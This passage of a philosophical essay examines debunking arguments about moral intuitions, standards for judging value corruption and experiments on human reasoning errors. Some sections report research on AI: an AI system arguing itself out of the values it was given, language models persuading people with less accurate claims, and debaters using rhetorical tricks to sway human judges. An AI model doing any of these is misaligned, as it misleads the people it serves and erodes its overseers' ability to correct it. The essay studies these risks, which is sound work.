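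A cult recruit may be close to that position. Suppose he learns that the group would have made him feel that the leader matters more than his family whether or not it was true. He should stop treating the feeling as evidence, but the discovery doesn't by itself show that his family matters more. Yeo complains that debunkers often tell people to suspend judgment when their arguments show only that people should become less confident by some amount. The amount depends on how much a person relied on the debunked intuition. Someone who never trusted it doesn't need to become less confident, and someone who trusted it far too little might even have to become more confident.

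The numbers are hard to get. Researchers can measure how often a medical test misses a disease by trying it on people known to have the disease, but nobody can test moral intuitions against a set of known moral truths without relying on other intuitions to compile the set. Yeo's calculation also assumes that learning the origin of an intuition gives no evidence about whether the claim is true. Some philosophers disagree. If survival is generally good, for example, the fact that evolution favored a belief may be some evidence for it. Yeo replies that defenders of this idea usually admit that the connection could be weak, in which case it may not be enough to restore high confidence.

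### Influences that are large or clearly distorting

Kumar and May argue that anyone who tries to debunk a wide range of moral beliefs at once faces a dilemma. The influences that clearly distort moral judgment tend to be small, and the large ones don't clearly distort it. The wording of a question is plainly irrelevant to what is right, but in a meta-analysis they cite, about 80 percent of the intuitions subject to such framing effects did not change. Disgust from an unrelated source sometimes makes people judge an act slightly more harshly, but it doesn't lead them to judge acceptable acts wrong.

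Evolution, on the other hand, has influenced nearly everything people value, partly by making them care about fairness, harm and returning favors, which are relevant to ethics. Kumar and May compare this to a child learning what is wrong from what makes her parent angry. The parent's anger can be a useful guide, even though anger sounds like a terrible one, because this parent gets angry when people lie, steal and treat others unfairly.

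Even if a person would have believed something different had some irrelevant detail changed, their belief need not come from a bad process. Demaree-Cotton, in *Debunking Arguments in Moral Psychology*, says that we learn very little from this dependence on an irrelevant detail about how the person arrived at the belief. A woman might oppose the death penalty only because she happened to sit next to a lawyer on a train. Where she sat has nothing to do with the death penalty, but the lawyer may have given her excellent reasons.

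The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who says that most human values are already corrupt. It is less serious for Dai's warning about AI. Nobody designed evolution or disgust to change people's minds about a particular question, but a system that tries out messages until people adopt new values would be searching for messages with a large influence. The critic would then only have to show that the influence distorts.

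Dai expected bad judgment mainly because of unfamiliarity. The psychologist Joshua Greene similarly argues that people shouldn't trust quick emotional reactions to moral problems for which evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared them. Kumar and May accept the principle but say that whether people lack the relevant experience depends on the case. People surely lack experience with Dai's computer game full of accidental creatures. But they have thousands of years of experience with flattery and power, so if these corrupt anyone, unfamiliarity is not the reason.

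### Judging by present values

A critic still has to say what makes a change in values a change for the worse. The simplest standard is what the person values now. A mother who loves her children can say that a pill would corrupt her if it made her indifferent to them. To say this, she needs to know only what she cares about and what the pill does. She doesn't have to accept moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anybody thinks or feels.

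The self-defeat reply is weak here. It could cast doubt on her belief about the pill, which is an ordinary factual belief. But it can't show that her love is the wrong standard, because she doesn't claim it is the right one for everybody. She can agree that other inputs gave her this love and still refuse the pill.

The standard fails in other ways. It can't show that her present values are already corrupt, and if she applies it strictly, she must count every change in her basic values as corruption, including changes we would call growing up. A slave owner who judged by his present values would have to treat an abolitionist's influence as a danger. People's present values also conflict with one another, as when a woman enjoys a rival's failures but wishes she didn't.

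### Judging by an idealized self

Christiano's standard allows for moral growth, because it asks what the person would value under better conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a strong form of this idea, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favor it after some process of idealization. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings. In another, Betty is passionate about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend, and she would reject the passion if she knew this. We can say that both are making a mistake by appealing only to their own values.

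Choosing the process is difficult. No human brain could hold full information, even though it may sound like a neutral standard. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to the original Carlsmith. This being may have discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. The order in which someone learns things might also affect what they end up valuing.

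New information can look like a corrupting input. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist knows it would do the same to her. Should her idealized self have read it? If she reads it, she will think it helped her see the truth.

An idealization that excludes manipulation needs a definition of manipulation. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who could talk people into anything. By that test, people's love of their home towns would also be suspect, since they would have loved other towns if they had grown up there. The test could also miss a dangerous message, which might work because of its content.

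A person could instead choose the process based on her present attitudes, but if they conflict, they may not determine a choice. If they do determine one, that choice becomes the one thing she can't be wrong about, even though some people would happily choose a process that ends in brainwashing. Asking what process her idealized self would choose doesn't help either, because a man whom brainwashing has turned into a fanatic may say it showed him the truth.

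Carlsmith thinks idealized selves can still be useful. Many different versions of a person might agree on some things, for example that torturing cats would be a mistake. He treats these selves as advisers, and thinks the person still has to decide which ones to listen to.

An idealized standard doesn't require moral realism, and many people adopt one because they reject realism. But it is more exposed to the self-defeat reply than present values are, because the critic has to predict what people would think in conditions nobody has experienced, and she has to choose those conditions using her own judgment. If hidden corruption has affected her, she may prefer an idealization that approves of it. The reply is weaker when very different idealizations condemn the same change, because they would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

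### Judging by consistency

Kumar and May recommend comparing a person's moral judgments with one another. Their example is Frank, who thinks dog fighting is wrong but factory farming is acceptable. Suppose he discovers that he judges them differently only because he is familiar with dogs and not with farm animals. If he agrees that familiarity is irrelevant, he should give up at least one of the judgments and keep whichever he has more independent reason to believe.

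The self-defeat reply is weakest here. The critic argues from Frank's own values, so he doesn't have to trust hers, much as a sceptic can borrow an opponent's premises for a reductio. Yeo likewise describes debunking arguments as showing a tension among a person's own judgments that remains even if there is no debunker to argue with. The critic doesn't need moral realism either, since Kumar and May think any plausible account of ethics has to allow for mistakes.

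Someone can still ask how Frank knows that familiarity is irrelevant. Yeo answers with a comparison to an optometrist, who has to use her own eyesight to check other people's. Nobody thinks optometrists should stop testing eyes for that reason, but a patient who learned that the optometrist was drunk would have good reason to ignore the result. Yeo tentatively proposes that a debunking argument works when people have enough justification for the judgments it relies on, and more than they have for the judgments it attacks.

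Critics have to describe the difference between the cases fairly. Kumar and May warn that someone might claim that a supporter of affirmative action treats people differently because of skin color, when her actual reason is a history of mistreatment.

The larger weakness is that consistency is a very easy standard to meet. A woman who valued honesty last year but doesn't now has changed her mind without contradicting herself. A cult might even make its members' values more consistent by persuading them to give up any that conflict with obedience.

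### Judging by moral truth

If the standard is moral truth, an input corrupts people's values when it moves them away from the correct ones, whatever they or their idealized selves would say. The consistent cult member's values would count as corrupted by this standard. This is probably what most people mean when they call somebody corrupt. If moral truth has to hold whatever anybody thinks, the standard requires moral realism, and the critic needs some way of knowing the moral truths.

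Baras (2020) argues that robust moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths outside the natural world, is more open to debunking than its rivals when combined with the views that usually accompany it. If natural selection shaped people's values to help them reproduce, and moral truth played no part, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched the moral truth.

The philosopher William FitzPatrick replies that people can get past their evolved tendencies through careful moral reflection. When they condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls, he says, they do so because they grasp what makes it unjust. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, answers that reflection has to start from intuitions about what counts as a reason, and evolution shaped those too. He compares someone reflecting on these intuitions to a scientist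 who receives inaccurate data from incompetent assistants. Thinking hard about the data won't make it accurate, and ethics has no independent source of data to check it against.

McKay says that this doesn't threaten factual reasoning, even though evolution also shaped the minds that do physics and logic. Primates that misjudged causes or quantities died sooner, so selection favored roughly accurate beliefs about them, and people built science and mathematics on those beliefs. Having true moral beliefs gave no such advantage. Plantinga would dispute how far this vindicates science. But if McKay is right, a critic can use factual reasoning to undermine moral judgments without undermining that reasoning, and the self-defeat reply fails against that critic.

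If no moral judgment is justified, however, then neither is the judgment that a cult made its members' values worse. The critic can report how their values changed, but she can't call the change corruption by the standard of moral truth. Kumar and May quote a related point by the philosopher Katia Vavova. If we assume nothing about what morality is like, so that the right thing to do might turn out to be staring at the sun all day, we can't tell whether evolution pushed us toward the truth or away from it. So a critic who measures corruption by moral truth has to hold that some people's moral judgments are sound, and can therefore claim only partial corruptibility.

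### Choosing values for AI

Dale and Saad ask what evolutionary debunking arguments would mean for people who have to decide which values an AI system should act on. They don't assume that these arguments are sound, and they call the arguments' standing extremely controversial. But an argument can reduce a person's confidence in her values even if she isn't sure that it works.

According to the most ambitious version of the argument, evolution shaped human values without tracking normative truth, so they are deeply mistaken and nobody can correct them. A designer who accepted this couldn't even make a reasonable guess about what values to give an AI system. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is also a normative judgment, which the argument would undermine. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are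 probably the least plausible. Narrower arguments can still cause trouble. If one discredited the belief that human beings matter more than other creatures, designers might not know how to weigh human interests against those of AI systems.

Giving up moral realism doesn't clearly solve this. Suppose moral truth is whatever people would settle on after fully informed reflection, and a man believes that wasting food is always wrong. If certain facts about evolution mean that such reflection would remove his belief, evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief. Dale and Saad conclude that designers must account for debunking whether they align AI with human preferences, the result of a fair procedure or moral principles. For instance, a voting procedure needs a rule about who can vote, and evolved bias against outsiders may have shaped that rule.

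An AI system could also use these arguments on itself. It would know that the people who chose its original values often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. It might even look for arguments against values it would rather not have. Dale and Saad therefore think it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little in response to debunking than too much. A bad response could make a safe system dangerous, while even a good one wouldn't fix a system that was already dangerous. They also want human overseers to be able to correct the system's mistakes.

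They propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that persuades one member to approve something terrible might not persuade another, and the parliament would then do nothing. They sketch a test with three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, fine-tuned to reason like a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would stop it.

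This would work only if the members didn't share a weakness, and three copies of one model might well share one. The parliament also relies on inaction being safe, which Dale and Saad admit is not true in combat or on a highway.

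## Experiments on faulty reasoning, and what they rely on

Experiments can help show whether several advisers share a weakness, and psychologists have tested human reasoning in the laboratory since the 1960s. Their results give the corruptibility argument some of its firmest support, because they count right and wrong answers instead of relying on stories about cults. But marking an answer wrong requires an answer key, which people have to write. If people reason as badly as the experiments suggest, a defender of human judgment can ask why anyone should trust the experimenters.

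One of the oldest experiments is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes a version with four half-covered cards. Cards A and B show their left halves, A with a circle and B blank. Cards C and D show their right halves, C with a circle and D blank. Participants have to name the cards they would need to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The answer is A and D, because a blank under A's cover or a circle under D's would break the rule.

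Only 5 of 128 university students got this right. The most common wrong answers were to choose both A and C, or only A. Many people who had chosen only A then uncovered D, found a circle, and agreed that the rule was false, but still insisted that they had only needed to see A.

The answer key here is hard to dispute, because anyone who uncovers card D can see the rule fail. In other experiments, the key comes from the rules of logic and probability, and one can ask what makes those rules correct.

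### Cohen's argument that the answer key rests on intuition

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational in any deep way. As Stich explains the argument, rules of good reasoning rest on people's intuitions about whether particular pieces of reasoning are right. A theorist gathers these intuitions and looks for the simplest principles that fit most of them. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, and many also use it in ethics.

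Cohen argued that a psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions, and simplify them in the same way, as someone working out the rules for how people ought to reason. He concluded that the two accounts must match. If psychologists ever found an ability that differed from the rules, the intuitions behind it would be evidence that the rules needed revising.

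Cohen accepted that people make mistakes. He relied on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the rules a speaker has internalized, and performance, what the speaker says and accepts. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) illustrates it with the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." English grammar may well allow this sentence, but it sounds like nonsense because people can't hold its structure in memory. Cohen thought that errors in reasoning were also failures of performance, due to causes such as inattention and poor memory. He added that some experiments merely test whether people have studied mathematics, and that in others the experimenter has used the wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

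Even if Cohen is right that people have the underlying ability to reason, this does little to weaken Dai's argument that human values and reasoning can be corrupted. A manipulator doesn't have to damage that ability, only to stop a person from using it. Similarly, a drunk driver may know the traffic laws perfectly and still be dangerous.

### Replies from Stich and Stein

Stich objects that Cohen assumes everybody has the same reasoning competence. French and Korean speakers have internalized different grammatical rules, and nobody asks which set is correct. People may also reason by different rules, and only research can show whether they do. But we do think some rules of reasoning are better than others. If competences differ, Cohen's method produces several standards of correct reasoning and no way to choose among them.

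Cohen could say that each person's rules are right for that person, or that the majority's rules are right for everyone. Stich rejects both because either could make a plainly stupid inference correct. His example is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A golfer who plays her best round ever on Saturday will probably do worse on Sunday, even if nothing about her has changed. Most people seem to ignore this when they predict, and Stich says they therefore predict badly.

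He proposes using the considered judgments of experts as the standard. Sensible people who find regression to the mean hard to believe change their minds when they learn that statisticians accept it. On this view, studying irrationality involves no paradox, because the psychologist is comparing untrained people with trained ones, as someone might do in physics. The view also offers some hope, since people can learn to reason better, but it makes the research depend on the experts' judgment.

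Stich also answers two arguments he finds in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. According to one, we can describe people as having beliefs only if we treat them as rational, so no experiment could discover irrational believers. Stich replies that the people who insisted on uncovering only card A had inconsistent beliefs, and we have no trouble saying what those beliefs were. We only need to assume that other people are like us, and we can imagine making the same mistake. If someone's errors were so strange that we couldn't imagine making them, we would no longer know what to say they believed. This is a problem for anyone who claims total corruption, because a critic has to know what people believe before she can say that all of it is wrong.

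Stich disputes the other argument, that natural selection favors ways of thinking that produce true beliefs. He describes rats that ate food with an unusual flavor and were then made ill by a dose of radiation. They avoided the flavor from then on, although the food had done them no harm. Natural selection may well favor a cautious rule that is usually wrong, if the occasional poisoning it prevents is bad enough.

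Even a reliable rule can fail outside the setting that shaped it. Stich mentions a toad that learns after one try not to eat a foul-tasting millipede, but will swallow metal pellets rolled past it until it can hardly move. He thinks people make similar mistakes when they apply old habits of thought to problems their ancestors never had. The toad illustrates Dai's small region, because it doesn't notice that it has left its own. But the example doesn't show how small the human region is, since people can work out that a pellet isn't food.

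The philosopher Edward Stein found Cohen's argument appealing at first but rejected it in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994). He goes on to argue in *Without Good Reason* that only a much more advanced science of the mind can settle whether humans are rational, and that anyone who already feels sure either way is relying on "incomplete empirical evidence and unsupported conceptual claims".

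J. D. Kenyon, who reviewed Stein's book for Times Higher Education, accepted most of its criticisms but preferred Hume's view that reason naturally leads to truth unless something interferes. Kenyon suspected that Stein too quickly treated systematic errors as built in, when people may only be prone to depart from sound rules in particular circumstances. A critic of human judgment can accept either view. If people reason well except in particular circumstances, they are still partly corruptible, and someone who wants to mislead them needs to find or create those circumstances.

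### Linda the bank teller

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns an imaginary woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

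Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Imagine a hundred women who fit her description, of whom five are bank tellers. The feminist bank tellers are all among those five, so there are at most five of them. In general, the probability that A and B are both true is never higher than the probability that A is true. This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging the combination more probable the conjunction fallacy. They proposed that people judge how probable something is by how well it fits the description. Linda doesn't seem much like a bank teller, but she seems a bit more like a feminist one.

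Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to eliminate the error. They changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, and 57 percent of a new group of 75 still rated the second statement higher. They showed 58 students an argument for each answer, and 65 percent preferred the argument for the wrong answer. When they offered 60 students an imaginary $10 bet on either statement, 56 percent bet on the feminist bank teller.

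Doctors did no better. The researchers asked 103 hospital physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition was to have them. On average, 91 percent of the answers ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

A student who makes this mistake usually accepts the conjunction rule when it is stated in general terms. When Tversky and Kahneman later confronted 24 physicians with their own answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended them. The researchers were therefore judging people by a rule those people accepted, much as Kumar and May would point out to Frank that his views on dogs and farm animals conflict. This answers part of Cohen's worry about where the standard for correct answers comes from.

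The form of the question also greatly affected the error rate in a problem about a health survey. Students estimated what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students made the error of giving a higher figure for the second. When the researchers told a different group that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many belonged in each category, the error rate fell to 25 percent. It fell to 11 percent in a group that also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

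So most of these students reasoned well once they had people to count. Counting is also the easiest way to prove the conjunction rule, so the researchers' standard for a correct answer relies on the kind of reasoning the students did best.

### What the students thought the question meant

Some psychologists think the people who failed the Linda problem hadn't made a mistake. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible" and "supported by the evidence". Listeners usually assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. But if the question is about mathematical probability, Linda's life story is irrelevant, because the answer would be the same for anybody. A sensible listener might therefore conclude that the experimenter is asking which statement makes a more believable story,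 and choose the one that describes Linda as a feminist bank teller.

To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the question to an imaginary person who didn't know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

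This is a small group, and the students gave their paraphrases after answering, so some may have been describing an impression of Linda that had already misled them. Tversky and Kahneman also had evidence from problems that never mention probability. In one, they offered students $25 if the sequence they picked came up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, but 65 percent of those playing for real money preferred the longer one, apparently because it contained more green.

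The drop in errors when people count fits both accounts. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting helps people see that one group lies inside the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that "how many" is less ambiguous than "how probable". The die experiment makes it hard to believe that misunderstanding explains the whole effect, but the Munich study suggests that it explains some of it. If so, the 85 percent figure overstates how badly people reason, because some of the students gave a good answer to a different question.

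### Whether expertise protects people

Stich's standard depends on experts reasoning better than other people. Training in statistics seems to help with the Linda problem. When people rated each statement on a nine-point scale, 82 percent of a mostly untrained group made the error, compared with 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. But when Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements in a list of eight, 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science made the error. Training seems to have helped people apply the rule once they noticed it was relevant, without changing what seemed likely to them.

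Samuels and colleagues report a similar failure at Harvard Medical School. Researchers told staff and students about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people, then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. Among a thousand people, about fifty healthy ones will test positive, along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2 percent. Only 18 percent of the group came close to this, and 45 percent said the chance was 95 percent.

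The most direct evidence on moral judgment comes from Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave moral cases in different orders to several hundred professional philosophers, to other academics and to people outside universities. The order changed the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers went on to endorse. In a 2015 follow-up, they asked some participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who said they were experts on the issue were just as susceptible.

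This is a more serious problem for Stich's standard in ethics than in statistics. A statistician who gets the Linda problem wrong can check the answer against the proof of the conjunction rule. Moral philosophers often use their judgments about cases to decide which principles to accept, so if the order of the cases affects both the judgments and the principles, they may have nothing more reliable to check either against. As with the Loop case, Schwitzgebel and Cushman only had to assume that the order of the cases is irrelevant to what is right, so they didn't have to rely on those judgments themselves.

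### Political persuasion by AI

Laboratory puzzles show that people make mistakes, but Dai worried about somebody causing them deliberately. The largest tests of this so far concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. The researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

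Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual. The successful methods worked largely by getting the model to fill its messages with information. Where they made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

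People who change their minds don't necessarily end up with worse opinions. A woman who comes to support a new railway after talking to a chatbot may have learned something true about railways. Even if the chatbot gave her false information, the railway may still be a good idea. The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the most persuasive models exposed people to more falsehoods, and we can reasonably expect that some people believed them. But the experiments mainly measured how far people's political opinions moved, and most of those opinions can't be checked against an agreed correct answer. To call the change corruption, a critic would need to show that people ended up with more false beliefs, or that their new opinions were worse by one of the standards for values discussed earlier.

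### Tricks in AI debates

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that each system would expose the other's false claims, making honesty the best strategy. Some later studies found that debates helped judges who lacked expertise or information.

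Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks could mislead people judging a debate. They took four detective stories and had a language model write debates in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side padded its speeches, used impressive jargon, included logical fallacies, or leaned on information that the judge had heard early on. The researchers gave each trick to the truthful side in some debates and to the other side in others. They analyzed the verdicts of 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

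The tricks swayed people, who sided with the first speaker 67 percent of the time when that speaker used a trick and 50 percent of the time when the opponent did. Liu and colleagues report about half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), as the average shift toward the side using the trick. Estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to establish that any of them works by itself.

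The researchers kept a trick only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way, so 8.6 points is probably too high for tricks in general. But a system trying to win debates could test its speeches the same way before using them, which is the advantage Dai thought attackers would have.

People were also right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41 percent of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because the order was the same in every debate about a given story. The two figures therefore come from different stories, and two of the mysteries may just have been harder.

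Of the 88 people who correctly said which side had used a trick, 48 percent had sided with it, compared with 63 percent of everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect people from it. But Liu and colleagues asked about tricks only after the verdict, and people who have already rejected one side may be more likely to accuse it of trickery.

Because the tricks helped both sides equally, they had little effect on how often people were right overall. Suppose 60 percent of judges would name the real culprit without any tricks. If a trick moves 8.6 percent of judges, the figure becomes 68.6 percent when the honest side uses it and 51.4 percent when the other side does, which averages to 60. Someone whom jargon has pushed toward the real culprit now has a true belief, so they have not been corrupted if the standard is accuracy. But they have done badly at following the evidence, since the same jargon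 could have pushed them toward an innocent person.

The danger for AI training is that judges would reward tricks as well as honesty, and a system with a weak case has more reason to use them. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use, so they didn't show that a system would learn them on its own.

### What the researchers had to trust

None of these researchers could do without human judgment, but they relied on different parts of it.

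| Experiment | What the researchers had to trust | Does the result cast doubt on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The four cards | Their eyesight and one step of logic | Hardly, since anyone can uncover card D |
| Linda and the health survey | The conjunction rule, counting, and their own reading of people's answers | Not on the rule or the counting, but people can misread each other's words |
| Moral cases in different orders | Random assignment, and the principle that order is irrelevant | No, although it casts doubt on using philosophers' verdicts as a standard |
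| Political persuasion by AI | Random assignment, counting, and fact-checking | Somewhat, since a persuasive falsehood could fool a fact-checker |
| Tricks in AI debates | The stories' solutions, the way they assigned people to debates, and counting | No |

Samuels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent for those who had seen 10 and 45 percent for those who had seen 65. As with Yeo's cat and boxes, the experimenters could tell that something had gone wrong without knowing the right answer, because the numbers were assigned at random and had nothing to do with UN membership.

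Fact-checking is the weakest item in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues had too many claims for people to check by hand, so they used a language model and compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. If persuasive falsehoods fooled the checkers as well as the public, the checkers would have passed too many of the false claims made by the most persuasive models, and the real loss of accuracy would be larger than the one reported. If the checkers were instead too harsh on messages full of facts, the real loss would be smaller, which is why the comparison with professionals matters.

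Some findings do apply to the researchers. Samuels and colleagues report that when people say they are 100 percent certain of their answers to fairly hard factual questions, they are right only about 80 percent of the time. Warning them doesn't help, and neither does offering money or French champagne for accuracy. Psychologists who feel certain of their conclusions should probably be less certain, as should anyone who feels certain of the corruptibility argument, but lowering their confidence from 100 percent to 80 would still leave them fairly confident.

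The conjunction fallacy bears more directly on Dai's forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

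Someone might similarly forecast that AI systems will become far more persuasive than people, that somebody will use them to change other people's values, that the changes will be for the worse, and that nobody will be able to reverse them. Each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of only 0.41. A reader who finds the story convincing because its steps fit together is making the same mistake as the forecasters.

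But Tversky and Kahneman warned that people also trust plans too much, because a careful plan describes success, while failure can happen in many separate ways that each seem unlikely. If a plan for safe AI needs ten independent things to go right, and each has a 95 percent chance of going right, the plan has about a 40 percent chance of failing.

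## Whether critic and defender are equally suspect

The second half of the self-defeat reply builds on the fact that both sides can be misled. People who fear superhuman persuaders can trust a vivid forecast too much, as can people who trust human oversight when they see a careful plan. Any further reasoning from the critic of human judgment is also human, so she seems no better placed than the defender, and an onlooker seems to have no reason to side with either.

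### Fallible and equally fallible

A pharmacist and her five-year-old son can both miscount pills, but if she counts thirty and he counts thirty-two, nobody would trust the two counts equally. The defender needs critic and defender to be equally likely to be wrong about how easily human judgment can be corrupted. Pointing out that both are human and fallible doesn't establish this, since the same is true of the pharmacist and her son.

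When people do have evidence that they are equals, disagreement should worry them. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have equally good records, and neither seems tired or drunk. Each should then become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. So if the defender could show that the two sides were equals, both would have to suspend judgment, as in Silva's result about intuition, and the defender would lose his own confidence that human judgment is safe to follow.

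The defender may answer that he doesn't have to show equality, because the critic can't show that she is the better judge. Christensen tests this kind of reasoning by imagining a man in a tinfoil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded, and that Elvis has told him only people in foil hats can think straight. The man disputes almost everything you believe, including your sanity. If you set aside everything in dispute, you have almost no way to show that you are more reliable than he is. If people had to give way whenever they lacked such proof, you would have to take him seriously. Christensen prefers a rule on which people give way to the extent that they have good independent reason to think the other person is their equal, and you have no such reason in the case of the man in the hat.

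By that rule, the defender has to produce evidence that critics of human judgment are no better than he is at judging this question. A drawback is that the rule also protects the man in the hat. A cult recruit who has learned to dispute everything outsiders believe shares few beliefs with them that could show him they are his equals. But the two sides in the dispute about corruption agree on much more. Christiano and Shah agreed with Dai that some inputs corrupt people, and everyone involved trusts arithmetic and ordinary testimony. They can use these shared beliefs to find out who judges what well.

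### Calling the other side biased

Either side could try to break the tie more quickly by calling the other biased, accusing critics of gloom or defenders of vanity. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines when such a charge is a good reason to discount an opponent's opinion.

People sometimes argue that since they are right, and their opponent is clever and has the same evidence, only bias can explain his mistake. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it would work against anybody, including a roomful of experts, and a person who relied on it would never have to change her mind. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, describes a similar absurdity, in which you conclude that you are a better judge than your adviser just by noting your disagreements and assuming that he made most of the mistakes.

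The charge is fairer when the evidence leaves no room for doubt, as with members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the Earth from space. Few philosophical arguments are that strong, and neither side in this debate has one.

Discounting someone's opinion can also be fair when you know of a particular cause of bias. Suppose you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a high-school music contest, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. If you learn that he is Aksel's father, you can discount his opinion because parents overrate their children, without relying on your own opinion of the playing. But Ballantyne adds that you should look for anything that offsets the bias, such as the father being a professional judge trained in fairness. A defender who says that gloom drives the critics should do the same. Christiano's agreement with much of Dai's argument makes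 that explanation harder to defend, because his own proposals rely on human overseers, which gave him a motive to reject the argument.

A person may also reason that one side must be biased and that she knows it isn't hers, but research on how people judge bias makes this reasoning hard to defend. The philosopher Richard Fumerton argues similarly that he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and can therefore partly discount their disagreement. Ballantyne credits him with honesty, since most people reason this way without admitting it.

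### The bias blind spot

People see much more bias in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross tested for it directly in 2002 and found that it was widespread. One cause, as Ballantyne explains, is that people judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Someone who has tried hard to be fair remembers the effort and takes it as evidence of success.

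In 2007 Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether the difference would disappear if people knew what others had been thinking. They gave observers other people's reports of their own thoughts. The observers believed the reports were accurate but still attributed more bias to those people than to themselves. Participants also insisted that their own behavior had no bearing on whether they were biased.

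Ballantyne describes two other causes. People tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so they suspect bias in anyone well informed who disagrees. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw more self-interested bias in him than supporters of the decision did. People also think too well of themselves. In a 1977 study, 94 percent of college teachers rated their own work as above average. If "average" means the middle of the group, at least 44 percent of the teachers were wrong, but the figure doesn't show which ones. Similarly, the blind spot shows that feeling unbiased is very weak evidence of being unbiased, but not that any particular person is more biased than she thinks.

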